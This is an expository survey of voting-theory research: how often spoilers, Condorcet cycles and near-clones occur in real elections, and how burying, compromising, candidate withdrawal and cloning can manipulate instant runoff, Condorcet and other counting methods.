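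If every voter gives full marks to one of the last two options and nothing to the other, score voting becomes majority rule, and every majority cycle produces a spoiler again. Electowiki's *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* therefore limits its claim that rating methods avoid spoilers to voters who use an absolute scale and do not vote strategically.

### Whether voters can keep to a fixed standard

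Balinski and Laraki propose that voters judge each option separately, in a common language of grades. A voter who thinks C would make a "good" mayor has no reason to change that grade when R enters. Even if some voters do adjust their scores, R's supporters can always approve both R and C, which plurality does not allow, but a ballot that approves both does not help R beat C.

There is little direct evidence about how voters behave. Menton's argument concerns only what a rational voter would do. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki describe successful uses of their method, but these do not show what grades voters would have given if the list of options had been different. A direct experiment would give similar groups of voters lists that differ by one option and compare the grades they gave to the options on both lists.

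Voters may also disagree about what the grades mean. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* illustrates this with two teachers. Mr. Easy gives a B for anything above 60 per cent, while Ms. Measly requires 85 for a B and gives a D for anything up to 65. Jack scores 63 with Easy and 88 with Measly, so he gets two Bs. Jill scores 89 and 64, so she gets a B and a D. Jill has the higher total score but the worse grades. Morreau proves that when nobody knows where graders draw their lines, no rule that meets conditions like Arrow's can guarantee a ranking that reflects the graders' underlying opinions, even though the ballots contain grades.

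Maskin objects that strength of feeling is also hard to check. Offering somebody a choice between X and Y tests which one they prefer, but there is no similar test of how much they prefer it. He adds that score voting gives people a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options, while majority rule does not.

A small committee can deal with some of this by agreeing on what each grade requires before it sees the options. Morreau points out that written definitions are only a partial help, because terms such as "very good" are open to interpretation. A committee with measurable criteria, such as a maximum price or a minimum number of years' experience, can hold its members to a fixed standard more easily than a city can hold its voters to one in a mayoral election.

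## How often extra candidates change real results

Researchers have searched for spoilers in the ballots of hundreds of single-winner elections. Their results are most relevant to the choice between instant runoff and Condorcet methods. The two can elect different winners only when instant runoff eliminates the Condorcet winner or when there is no Condorcet winner, so the choice depends partly on how often either happens.

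### American elections from 2004 to 2022

Graham-Squire and McCune collected the ballots from 182 American elections, most of them for mayor or city council. They included only elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, because a candidate with a majority would still win if any of the losers were removed. They found a spoiler in three elections, or 1.6 per cent: Burlington in 2009, Minneapolis Ward 2 in 2021 and Alaska in August 2022. The Minneapolis election had no Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner lost in the other two, which make up 1.1 per cent of the 181 elections that had one.

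To find spoilers, Graham-Squire and McCune removed each losing candidate in turn and recounted. They also looked for groups of losers, but the number of possible groups doubles with every extra candidate. The 34 losers of the 2013 mayoral election in Minneapolis form more than 17 billion groups. In elections with many candidates, they therefore tried removing only single candidates and pairs. When there were more than 12 candidates, they also ran the count until ten remained and searched again among those.

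This search could have missed a spoiler only in an election that the Condorcet winner won. Ties aside, there is a spoiler whenever anyone else wins, and the three elections the search found are the only ones in the database that anyone else won.

Three cases in 182 elections are too few to estimate the spoiler rate precisely. If the 182 elections were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 5 per cent. The rate also depends on which elections are included. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 more American ranked-choice elections had a first-round majority, and including 100 of them would lower the rate to 1.1 per cent.

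An extra candidate is likely to change the result more often when a group has three strong options. In Alaska, Burlington and Minneapolis, the third-place candidate still had 28 to 32 per cent of the votes when three candidates remained. Many of the other elections had no third candidate that strong, so they hardly tested the method.

### Resampled ballots and other counting methods

In an earlier study, which Graham-Squire and McCune summarise, David McCune and Jennifer Wilson found plurality considerably more prone to spoilers than instant runoff. Two of the 170 elections they studied had a spoiler under instant runoff. The larger database includes 147 of those 170 elections.

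McCune and Wilson also used resampling to check whether the low number of spoilers was luck. A computer draws ballots at random from a real election, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new electorate. It repeats this many times and checks each new set of ballots for spoilers. An election that barely avoided a spoiler will have one in many of its resampled versions. McCune and Wilson found low rates here too, so luck alone did not explain the original result. However, resampling only reuses ballots that were cast, so it cannot add a candidate who never ran.

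Results can vary more between real elections than between resamples of one election. Alaska voted again in November 2022 with the same three main candidates and a fourth who got less than 2 per cent. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, and Graham-Squire and McCune found no spoiler.

In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues removed one loser at a time from 444 political and large-organisation elections. They found 29 spoilers under plurality, eight under the Borda count, five under instant runoff and none under Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score.

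On these figures, plurality has about six times as many spoilers as instant runoff. The plurality count assumes that everyone would have voted for their first choice. A real plurality election would have fewer visible spoilers because, to avoid spoiling the result, some supporters of minor candidates would give up voting for their favorite and back a stronger candidate, and some minor candidates would give up running.

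Advocates of instant runoff sometimes count only minor candidates as spoilers, which would lower the method's spoiler rate further. FairVote's *Defining the spoiler effect* calls it misleading to say that Kurt Wright spoiled the Burlington election. Wright reached the final round, as did Palin in Alaska and Arab in Minneapolis. If only minor candidates count, Graham-Squire and McCune's database contains no spoilers. But Wright's presence still changed who won in Burlington.

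### Counts that include newer elections

Todd and Volić examined 510 American elections for public office between 2004 and 2024 and 28 elections for offices in the American Psychological Association. All but two of the 538, or 99.63 per cent, had a Condorcet winner. The exceptions were Minneapolis Ward 2 and a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. In Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

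Instant runoff eliminated Manigo and elected Hutchinson. Without Resnick, Manigo would have won, so Resnick was a spoiler in the broad sense. But ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle would also have elected Hutchinson, whose 46-vote loss is the smallest in the cycle. This election is another example of a cycle, but it gives no reason to prefer any of these methods to instant runoff. The only defeated Condorcet winners Todd and Volić discuss are those in Alaska and Burlington.

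The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, a research group that includes several of these authors, has analysed about 4,000 sets of real ballots, half of them from political elections. It concludes that instant runoff and Condorcet methods are the least prone to spoilers, and that they agree so often that choosing between them "will make little practical difference". *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections* (Volić, 2025) reports that plurality produced spoilers up to 15 times as often as ranked choice voting. According to The Fulcrum's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, the institute's full report describes Condorcet methods as the most resistant to spoilers.

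These studies share authors and many of the same ballots, often from a collection that FairVote assembled, so they do not independently confirm one another. Their agreement still shows that the result holds under different definitions and search methods.

When methods disagree, the election is usually close. In 430 elections, Calia and colleagues found 25 in which instant runoff and Baldwin's method chose different winners, mostly where the top two Borda scores were nearly equal. Such disagreements can still matter, because the two winners may not be equally acceptable. In Alaska, Begich beat Peltola head to head by more than 8,000 votes, with 52.5 per cent of the voters who ranked one above the other.

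### Online polls and small groups

Condorcet winners are less common outside public elections. The first four rows below come from Todd and Volić and the last two from Calia and colleagues.

| Ballots | Elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American elections | 538 | 99.63% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
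| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% |
| Trade unions and similar organisations | 69 | 95.7% |
| Baseball writers' awards | 77 | 97.4% |

The online polls come from a free service that anyone can use to rank anything. More than a quarter of them, 5,884, have no Condorcet winner. The cause can be a cycle or a tie between the two leading options, and Todd and Volić do not report how many polls had each.

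Ties are much more likely in a small group. Suppose each voter's preference between two options is like a coin toss. The options tie 14 per cent of the time with 32 voters, but only 0.3 per cent of the time with 70,794, the average in Todd and Volić's American elections. The polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, so ties probably explain why many of the other polls had none.

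*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that, under every method it tested, elections without a Condorcet winner were at least three times as likely to produce tied winners as elections in general. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because some methods also return several winners when there is a cycle.

Delemazure provides better evidence on cycles, using 2,581 small deliberation groups. Each group had five members, who ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's views. Under ranked pairs, removing a single losing statement changed the result in about 5 per cent of groups. This can happen only when there is no Condorcet winner. With five complete rankings, no two statements can tie head to head, so a group without a Condorcet winner must have a cycle. At least about 5 per cent of the groups therefore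 had one.

The corresponding figure in these groups was 10 per cent for instant runoff, 22 per cent for the Borda count and 26 per cent for plurality. Some of those cases involve ties, which are common when five people divide their first choices among four options. Delemazure counts any change in the set of tied winners as a change in the result. Even so, a committee has more reason than a city to care which method it uses, because it is more likely to have a spoiler. It also needs a clear rule for ties.

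### Near-clones in real ballots

Many of the options in small groups are similar but not exact clones. Delemazure measures how close two options are by the share of voters who rank other options between them and by the average number of options ranked between them, across all voters.

The share of voters who separate a pair of options can differ greatly from the average number of options voters put between them. Suppose 90 per cent of voters rank two of 100 options next to each other, and the other 10 per cent rank one of the two first and the other last. Only 10 per cent of voters separate the pair, but each of them puts 98 options in between, so the average across all voters is 9.8. With three options the two measures are always equal, because a voter can put at most one option between the pair.

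No method that follows the majority when two options are left can fully protect against near-clones. Suppose 50 voters rank A, B, C, another 50 rank C, B, A, and one ranks A, C, B. A and B are near-clones because only the last voter ranks C between them. A beats each of the others by 51 to 50, but if A drops out, C beats B by the same score.

Delemazure's weaker guarantee is that at least one of the two options can drop out without changing whether the winner comes from the pair or, if it doesn't, which other option wins. With three options and no tie for the win, ranked pairs and Schulze's method always meet this guarantee, but instant runoff meets it only for fairly close pairs. With four or more options, all three methods can fail to meet it. In one of his examples, scaled to 1,000 voters, only 13 voters separate A from B. The head-to-head results are as follows.

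| Head-to-head result | Margin |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 980 |
| B beats C | 12 |
| C beats A | 8 |
| A beats D | 4 |
| D beats B | 2 |
| C and D | Tie |

Ranked pairs accepts A's win over B and B's win over C, so it has to skip C's win over A. A therefore wins the election, as it does under Schulze's method. If either of the near-clones, A and B, drops out, the other loses. Without B, C's win over A counts and C wins. Without A, D wins.

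Every margin in this example is tiny except the one between the twins, and such failures are uncommon in practice. The next table covers pairs of options that at most a fifth of voters separate, excluding exact clones. It gives the percentage of pairs in which either option could be removed without affecting the result in the way just described, and the percentage in which at least one could.

| Method | Scottish elections, either | Scottish elections, at least one | Deliberation groups, either | Deliberation groups, at least one |
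|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 94 | 100 | 85 | 96 |
| Ranked pairs | 94 | 100 | 83 | 96 |
| Borda count | 84 | 92 | 71 | 93 |
| Plurality | 84 | 87 | 73 | 92 |

A method's guarantee about exact clones therefore predicts fairly well how it handles near clones. Instant runoff and ranked pairs do better than the other two methods in both settings, and perform about equally well. In 48 figure skating competitions, all four methods passed both tests for every such pair, because there was usually a clear winner.

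A group's need for this protection depends on who supplies the options. None of the 1,070 Scottish elections had exact clones, and more than 99 per cent of the very close pairs belonged to the same party. When Delemazure compared only candidates from different parties, an average of 45 per cent of voters separated the closest pair in an election. A single-winner election in which each party nominates one candidate should therefore have few near-clones. By contrast, 36.5 per cent of the deliberation groups had exact clones, about twice the 17.3 per cent that random rankings would produce. A committee choosing between drafts of the same motion is probably more like those groups than like a Scottish council ward.

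### Rankings that voters left out

Spoilers can go undetected when voters leave candidates unranked. If every voter ranked only one candidate, all the methods would elect the same person, and deleting a loser from the ballots would never change the winner. Across 430 real elections, Calia and colleagues found that 41.8 per cent of voters ranked one candidate and only 26.4 per cent filled every place on the ballot. They suspect that the methods would elect different candidates more often if fewer voters ranked only one.

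In 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, voters could not give a complete ranking because the ballot had too few places. In 95 of the 182, so many ballots were exhausted by the final round that the winner had less than half of the votes originally cast. The winner of a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors had less than a quarter.

Delemazure kept only the complete rankings from Scottish elections and counted each election as if it had a single winner. Removing one losing candidate changed the winner under instant runoff in 7 per cent of these elections, well above the American rate. Incomplete ballots may be one reason for the difference. Other possible reasons are that Scottish parties often nominate several candidates, because there are several seats to fill, and that some wards had only a few dozen complete ballots.

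*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) used several models of voters' preferences to fill in the rankings missing from exhausted ballots in 110 contests, held in New York City in 2021 and in Alaska and Portland, Oregon, in 2024. Completing the ballots was likely to change the outcome in only three contests. This tests whether instant runoff and STV would still have elected the same people, not whether complete ballots would contain more spoilers.

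*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* instead completes the ballots proportionally. For example, if 60 per cent of A's supporters who marked a second choice chose B, it assumes that 60 per cent of those who ranked only A would do the same. With the Minneapolis ballots completed this way, the cycle remains and its smallest margin rises from 19 votes to about 175. Missing rankings can therefore make a cycle look more fragile than it is, although the voters who left them out may differ from those who didn't.

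### Candidates who did not run

Past ballots also omit any moderates who stay out of races they expect to lose, as Foley and Maskin suspect some do. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) treat Alaska's first election under instant-runoff voting as a sign of a wider problem rather than an isolated case in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*. Simulations can test whether the problem is wider by including the kinds of candidates missing from past ballots.

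Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* simulated more than half a million Senate elections with voters modelled on American survey data. It found a "stark, consistent performance gap" in favour of Condorcet methods on measures that included resistance to spoilers. The gap remained in some scenarios where voters left candidates unranked. McCune and colleagues found that modelling voters more realistically largely removed the Condorcet advantage in electing moderates, which is a different measure. The institute's simulations, built from another survey, gave Condorcet methods only a slight edge overall.

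The simulations therefore disagree about the size of the advantage, though none of them favours instant runoff. Their results depend on assumptions about which candidates run and how strong they are, and real ballots aren't enough to verify those assumptions. Nobody has observed whether Condorcet methods would draw more moderates into races, because governments have hardly used these methods.

Researchers can check for cycles using surveys instead of ballots. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. Voters have little reason to mislead a pollster about their second choice, so strategic ballots are unlikely to explain why cycles are so rare in large electorates. However, the surveys cover only the parties and candidates that existed at the time.

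For a city now using plurality, this evidence strongly favours switching to instant runoff or a Condorcet method, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing one of those two over the other. At the rate in Graham-Squire and McCune's data, if a city had five elections a year without a first-round majority, instant runoff would reject a Condorcet winner about once every 18 years on average.

An average across elections counts a school board race the same as a presidential race. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Maine uses instant runoff to allocate its Electoral College votes, where a single failure would matter far more than one in a Minneapolis ward.

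## Voters who use a weak option to bury a rival

Most of the ballots in those studies come from elections in which voters had no reason to bury a rival. Under instant runoff, burying a rival cannot help a voter's favourite while that favourite is still in the race, but it can under a Condorcet method, which uses the whole ballot at once. Voters might fill in their lower rankings differently under a Condorcet method, and the method's small advantage on existing ballots might then disappear.

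### How burying works

Suppose A and B are the two strong candidates in an election with 100 voters, and most voters like D least.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | D |
| 44 | B | A | D |
| 6 | D | A | B |
| 5 | D | B | A |

A beats B by 51 to 49 and D by 89 to 11. B's 44 supporters can make A lose to D by ranking A last, although they cannot improve B's score against A, because they already rank B higher. A's supporters can likewise make B lose to D by ranking B last.

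| Who buries | A against B | A against D | B against D | Margin-based Condorcet methods | Borda count | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, 51–49 | A, 89–11 | B, 89–11 | A | A | A |
| B's supporters | A, 51–49 | D, 55–45 | B, 89–11 | B | B | A |
| A's supporters | A, 51–49 | A, 89–11 | D, 56–44 | A | A | A |
| Both | A, 51–49 | D, 55–45 | D, 56–44 | D | D | A |

When only B's supporters bury A, the majorities form a cycle. A's two-vote lead over B is the smallest margin in the cycle, so ranked pairs, Schulze's method, Split Cycle and minimax all elect B. When both sides bury the other's candidate, D beats both A and B, and every Condorcet method must elect D, the first choice of 11 voters. Instant runoff eliminates D first in every row, and A then beats B.

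Once B's supporters have buried A, A's supporters cannot make A win by burying B in return. They can only elect D, whom they like less than B. D is therefore likely to win only if both sides bury without knowing what the other will do. That could happen in a race this close, because neither side can be sure which of them is behind and needs to bury its rival to win.

The Borda count is easier to exploit. Sincere ballots give A 140 points and B 138, so three of B's supporters can elect B by burying A below D. Two of A's supporters can then reverse the result by burying B, and each side can keep responding this way. If 40 voters on each side do it, D wins with 102 points to A's 100 and B's 98. *5 general voting pathologies*, an online essay, compares such contests to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. According to the essay, habits of cooperation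 would probably prevent the worst in most groups, but it would be simpler not to use the Borda count.

### Whether voters would risk electing D

Critics of Condorcet methods think the last row of the table is a realistic danger. *The DH3 "Dark Horse plus 3 rivals" pathology*, a page by advocates of range voting, describes a version with three strong candidates and a "dark horse" whom hardly anyone wants. If the three have 40, 33 and 27 supporters, and every voter ranks the dark horse second to hurt their favorite's two rivals, the dark horse beats the three by 60 to 40, 67 to 33 and 73 to 27 without a single first choice. According to the page, this problem is so frequent and serious that some would say it destroys Condorcet methods and the Borda count.

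One reply is that burying takes information and coordination. In the example with A, B and D, B's supporters have to know that A is narrowly ahead and that D is too weak to win. At least 41 of the 44 must then bury A to change the result in B's favour. They have to rank D above A, because if all 44 rank only B, A still beats D by 45 to 11.

Burying is also risky. *DH3 utility calculation*, from the same website, describes a voter who values three rivals at 10, 9 and 8 and the dark horse at 0. If burying elects the dark horse instead of one of the rivals, the voter loses 9 on average. If it elects the voter's favourite, the gain is 4.3, which is 10 minus the other three candidates' average value of 5.7. On those figures, burying is worthwhile if it is a little more than twice as likely to succeed as to backfire. But the average of 5.7 assumes that, without burying, the dark horse was as likely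 to win as each of the other two rivals. If the dark horse otherwise had no chance, the gain is only 1.5, and burying would have to be six times as likely to succeed as to backfire.

A voter who thinks the main rival is nearly as bad as the dark horse loses much less if burying the rival elects the dark horse. Burying should therefore tempt voters more in a bitterly divided electorate than in one that would accept any of the leading candidates.

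### Compromising under instant runoff

Instant runoff rewards a different kind of insincere voting, called compromising, in which voters move an acceptable candidate up, usually to first place, to stop a worse one from winning. Six of R's supporters could do this for C in the earlier 100-voter example with L, C and R, and Palin's supporters could have done it for Begich in Alaska.

Green-Armytage (2013) proves in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* that compromising never works under a Condorcet method if the sincere rankings have a Condorcet winner. Voters who prefer a challenger to that winner already rank the challenger higher, so moving the challenger to the top doesn't change the head-to-head result between the two.

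Instant runoff also guarantees that a Condorcet winner who is the first choice of more than a third of voters is elected, and that no group can then get a result it prefers by voting insincerely. A candidate with more than a third of the votes cannot be last while three or more candidates remain, and a Condorcet winner always wins the final round. A meets this condition with 45 first choices out of 100, but C, with 26, does not. Begich, with 28.5 per cent, and Montroll, in Burlington, with 29 per cent when three candidates were left, also fell short.

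Graham-Squire and McCune found that voters could have gained by compromising, or ranking a less-preferred candidate first, in seven of the 182 American elections they studied (3.8 per cent). In four of the seven, the tactic fails if too many voters use it. In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, McCarthy beat Bunney in the final round after Goings was eliminated. A group of 27,661 voters had ranked Bunney first, Goings second and McCarthy third. If 15,000 of them had put Goings first, McCarthy would have been eliminated and Goings would have beaten Bunney. If all 27,661 had done so, Bunney would have been eliminated instead and McCarthy would still have won.

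Graham-Squire and McCune think only the Alaskans who preferred Palin, then Begich, then Peltola could have worked out in advance that they should compromise. When the same three candidates ran again three months later, Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Few voters seem to have acted on the earlier result, even though a recent election is better information than any poll.

That is also a reason to doubt that many voters would bury. The comparison is imperfect, because only compromising requires voters to rank someone above their favourite. A campaign might find it easier to tell supporters whom to rank second than to ask them to rank someone else first.

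### How often insincere voting could succeed

Green-Armytage used simulations to estimate how often each method is vulnerable to strategic voting. For each simulated election, he found the winner on sincere ballots, then checked whether voters who all preferred some other candidate could elect that candidate by changing their votes while everyone else voted sincerely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that such opportunities exist under any ordinary ranked method, but not how common they are.

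He generated voters in three ways. In a spatial model, voters and candidates have random positions on one or more issues, and voters prefer closer candidates. In an "impartial culture" model, every ranking is equally likely. The third method used the American National Election Studies, surveys in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. The figures below are the percentages of survey-based elections open to strategy. The three-candidate figures for minimax also apply to ranked pairs and Schulze's method, if ties are ignored.

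| Method | Any strategy, 3 candidates | Any strategy, 6 candidates | Compromising alone, 3 candidates | Burying alone, 3 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 3 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimax | 28 | 57 | 1 | 21 |
| Plurality | 29 | 70 | 29 | 0 |
| Borda count | 55 | 92 | 20 | 30 |
| Approval voting | 58 | 88 | 22 | 50 |
| Range voting | 59 | 93 | 22 | 45 |

A simple strategy is usually enough. In 96 per cent of the cases where strategy could work under minimax, averaged over the three sources, it succeeded if everyone who preferred the challenger to the sincere winner ranked the challenger first and the sincere winner last. The figure for instant runoff was 67 per cent. In many of the remaining instant-runoff cases, some voters may need to rank a weak candidate first so that their favourite faces, and beats, that candidate in the final round.

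Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman tested 54 methods in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), using three candidates and six sources of voter preferences. Their largest source was a long-running German survey, from which they built 126,637 elections. Strategic voting could succeed in 2 per cent of these elections under instant runoff, 15 per cent under minimax, 23 per cent under plurality, 28 per cent under approval voting and 38 per cent under the Borda count.

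Instant runoff loses its lead in resisting strategy when voters and candidates lie along a single line. A centre squeeze is more likely on a line, and it gives voters a reason to compromise. In Green-Armytage's spatial model with 99 voters, three candidates and one issue, strategy could succeed in 17 per cent of elections under instant runoff and 15 per cent under minimax. With two issues the figures were 7 and 19 per cent, and with four issues 3 and 20 per cent. The single-line result matters because ballots in Alaska and Maine fit a line fairly well.

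The simulations measure how often voters could gain by voting insincerely, which may differ from how often they would try. An opportunity counts even if nearly every supporter of a candidate would have to take part, and even if the other side could counter it. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could account for both difficulties and for the risk of backfiring. Including these would probably narrow the gap between minimax and instant runoff, since burying can backfire by electing a candidate whom nearly everyone dislikes. Still, the simulations show that a city adopting minimax, ranked pairs or Schulze's method can't assume its voters will have as little reason to vote insincerely as they do now.

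### Combining head-to-head comparison with elimination

A group can elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and use elimination to settle cycles. Green-Armytage compares four ways of doing this in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections* ("Hare" is another name for instant runoff). The simplest, which he credits to Chris Benham, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices until one of those left beats all the others head to head. A second method finds the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group, then holds an instant runoff among them. The other two are variations on these and nearly always choose the same winner.

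If B's supporters bury A in the example with A, B and D, they create a cycle, and Benham's method eliminates D and elects A. Burying therefore gains them nothing. If both sides bury each other's candidate anyway, D still wins, as under any Condorcet method.

In Green-Armytage's simulations with four issues and six candidates, strategic voting could succeed in about 7 per cent of elections under the hybrids, 9 per cent under instant runoff and 48 per cent under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method. These figures are lower bounds, because he assumed that all strategic voters cast identical ballots. He explains that burying a candidate does not reduce that candidate's first choices, so it seldom works against a hybrid unless the buried candidate already has the fewest first choices in the cycle.

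But a candidate in the middle may well have the fewest first choices. In the example with L, C and R, C has 26 first choices and wins under a hybrid if everyone votes sincerely. If 15 of L's 38 supporters rank R above C, R beats C by 51 to 49, which creates a cycle. The hybrid then eliminates C and elects L. Under ranked pairs, Schulze's method and minimax, L's supporters never gain by burying C. If all 38 do it, R's four-vote loss to L is the smallest in the cycle, so these methods elect R, the candidate L's supporters like least.

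Alaska's August 2022 ballots follow the same pattern. Under a hybrid, Begich would have won on the ballots as cast, but 18,799 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first and Begich second could have elected Peltola by putting Palin above Begich. Under ranked pairs, the same tactic could not have elected Peltola, and Palin would have won if more than about 21,400 of these voters had used it. Bristow-Johnson's version of instant runoff, which compares the bottom two candidates in each round, behaves like the hybrids in all three examples. The hybrids are therefore good at protecting a strong front-runner from burying, but less good at protecting compromise candidates whom instant runoff eliminates too early.

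Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that adding a Condorcet check to instant runoff never makes an election vulnerable to strategic voting if it wasn't already. With three candidates, the same elections are vulnerable with or without the check, but the check does change which voters could gain from strategy. In Alaska, Palin's supporters could have gained by compromising under instant runoff, while Peltola's could have gained by burying under a hybrid with the check.

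Like instant runoff, the hybrids also have the fault that a candidate can win by losing support. Suppose seven voters rank X, Y, Z, ten rank Y, Z, X and six rank Z, X, Y. The majorities form a cycle, so Z is eliminated with the fewest first choices, and X beats Y to win. If two of Y's ten supporters move Z above Y, X is eliminated instead, and Y beats Z to win.

### Committees and the default option

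Members of a committee often know one another's views, can agree on a plan before the meeting, and may need fewer people to carry it out. In Green-Armytage's simulations with nine voters, three options and random rankings, strategy could succeed 14 per cent of the time under instant runoff, 35 per cent under minimax and 59 per cent under the Borda count.

Many committees put a default such as "further discussion" on the ballot. Under Debian's rules, an option that fails to beat the default drops out before the rest of the count, which gives some protection against a dark horse. If the 89 voters who prefer A and B to D also rank the default above D, D drops out and cannot complete a cycle. To bury A under D, B's supporters would have to rank D above the default as well. In *Re: Range Voting* (2007), an exchange on a Debian mailing list, one participant doubts that a Condorcet method with a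 default can elect a dark horse. The reply is that extra candidates could lead voters to rank the default below the dark horse.

Members can also bury a rival under the default. Suppose D in the first example is "further discussion", so that 11 members want more talk and the other 89 would accept either proposal. If B's 44 supporters rank further discussion above A, A loses to it by 55 to 45 and drops out, and B wins. A's victory over B never counts, so a different rule for cycles would not help. If A's supporters do the same to B, both proposals drop out and the committee decides nothing, although 89 members wanted a decision.

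The group can then vote again, so mutual burying harms the group less than electing a bad candidate would. This also makes burying less risky for members to try. If there is a deadline and doing nothing would be as bad as electing D, members risk as much as voters in a public election do.

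## Candidates who enter, withdraw or are duplicated on purpose

Candidates can exploit a voting method too, even when every voter ranks sincerely. In 1934, Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost Oregon's Republican primary for governor to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. As Berker and colleagues recount, the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923. Either Republican could have won if the other had dropped out and about two thirds of that candidate's voters had switched to him.

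A group can respond to these tactics by choosing a counting method under which other candidates' entry or withdrawal seldom changes the winner, or by changing the rules for getting on the ballot. Entry rules keep out some candidates whom people want to vote for, so the case for them depends on how much of the problem remains under a good counting method.

### Why some losers gain by withdrawing

In 2001, Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved that no ordinary ranked method can completely remove candidates' incentive to withdraw. Their theorem covers methods that choose a single winner from voters' rankings of whoever is running, with at least three possible candidates. The candidates don't vote. Each likes their own victory best and may rank the others in any order. A method is candidate stable if, when everybody is running, no candidate can get a result they prefer by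 dropping out. The theorem shows that a candidate-stable method must have a dictator if it elects any candidate whom every voter ranks first.

In the earlier majority cycle among X, Y and Z, whoever wins, one of the losers can change the winner by dropping out. For example, if X wins, removing Y makes Z the winner, so Y will want to drop out if Y prefers Z to X.

The earlier argument from Arrow's theorem assumed that removing a loser never changes the winner, no matter how many candidates have already withdrawn. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton assume this only when the full list of candidates is running, so their result is stronger. But Green-Armytage notes that their result doesn't apply to approval or range voting, which don't use rankings.

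It also relies on candidates being free to hold any opinion of their rivals. Berker and colleagues prove that if candidates' preferences about one another follow the groups of clones, then under a method that is independent of clones, running is a candidate's best choice whatever the others do. But candidates may not believe this, and may drop out for fear of hurting their party or being blamed if it loses. Berker and colleagues suggest that this may be why American parties still hold primaries before some elections that use instant runoff.

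### How often a loser could change the result

Green-Armytage used his spatial model, with 99 sincere voters and four issues, to estimate how often such opportunities arise. Candidates, like voters, prefer whoever has views closer to their own. He checked whether any one candidate could get a result they liked better by leaving the race, or by entering it and losing. The figures are percentages of simulated elections.

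| Method | Leaving, 3 running | Leaving, 5 running | Leaving, 15 running | Entering, 2 running and 5 outside | Entering, 2 running and 35 outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 9.1 | 25.1 | 54.6 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Two-round runoff | 1.5 | 9.3 | 44.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Instant runoff | 1.5 | 6.0 | 29.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 13.9 |
| Minimax | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

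Under plurality, a candidate who enters tends to split the vote with the rivals they like best, so withdrawing helps those rivals. Under the Borda count, an extra candidate tends to help similar candidates, as the duplicates discussed earlier did.

Under instant runoff, a candidate could gain by withdrawing less often than under plurality but more often than under minimax. This is possible in one election out of 67 with three candidates, and in nearly one in three with 15. Independence of clones doesn't prevent it, because candidates with random positions are rarely clones. A city that uses instant runoff therefore has much more reason to keep the final ballot short than one that uses a Condorcet method.

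These rates measure opportunities for a candidate who knows how everyone will vote and cares only about who wins. They don't cover deliberate copying. Minimax has the lowest rates for withdrawal, but it can reject a group of clones that a majority prefers to everyone else. That weakness matters more than these rates for a group whose members can copy options freely.

### Whether a manipulator can find the right additions

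In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it would be to rig a plurality election by adding candidates. In their model, an organiser knows how every voter would rank the registered candidates and a pool of possible extra ones, and can add a limited number from the pool to try to make a particular candidate win. Deciding whether any such addition would work is NP-complete. No known method solves every case quickly, and one that did would also provide quick solutions to a large class of other hard problems.

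Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010), in *Cloning in Elections*, proved the same for the Borda count and two-round runoffs. They also found that the task is often much easier if the organiser adds clones. Under plurality, any candidate with at least one first choice can draw level with the leader if the organiser replaces each stronger candidate with enough clones. Suppose three candidates have 60, 30 and 10 first choices. Replacing the first with six clones and the second with three leaves everybody on 10 if voters divide evenly among the clones. The organiser can't guarantee this, because voters may gather behind one clone. But if voters choose among the clones at random, adding enough of them makes success almost certain.

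Under the Borda count, copying a candidate who has no chance of winning can guarantee another candidate's victory. The longer version of *Cloning in Elections*, by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, gives an example with four voters. Three rank A, C, B, D and the fourth ranks D, C, B, A. A wins by 9 points to C's 8. If three versions of B replace the original, C wins by 16 points to A's 15, whatever order voters put the versions in. On a committee, a supporter of C could bring about this result by proposing two more drafts of B, without changing A or C.

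Minimax is open to cloning in theory, but the most extreme form requires an unlikely pattern of rankings. An organiser who clones the other options can make almost any option win if, for each clone, there is another that all voters but one prefer. This happened in one of a million random trials with five voters and 20 clones, and never with seven voters. When the race is close, a cycle among the clones with smaller majorities is enough, as in the earlier example with 99 ballots.

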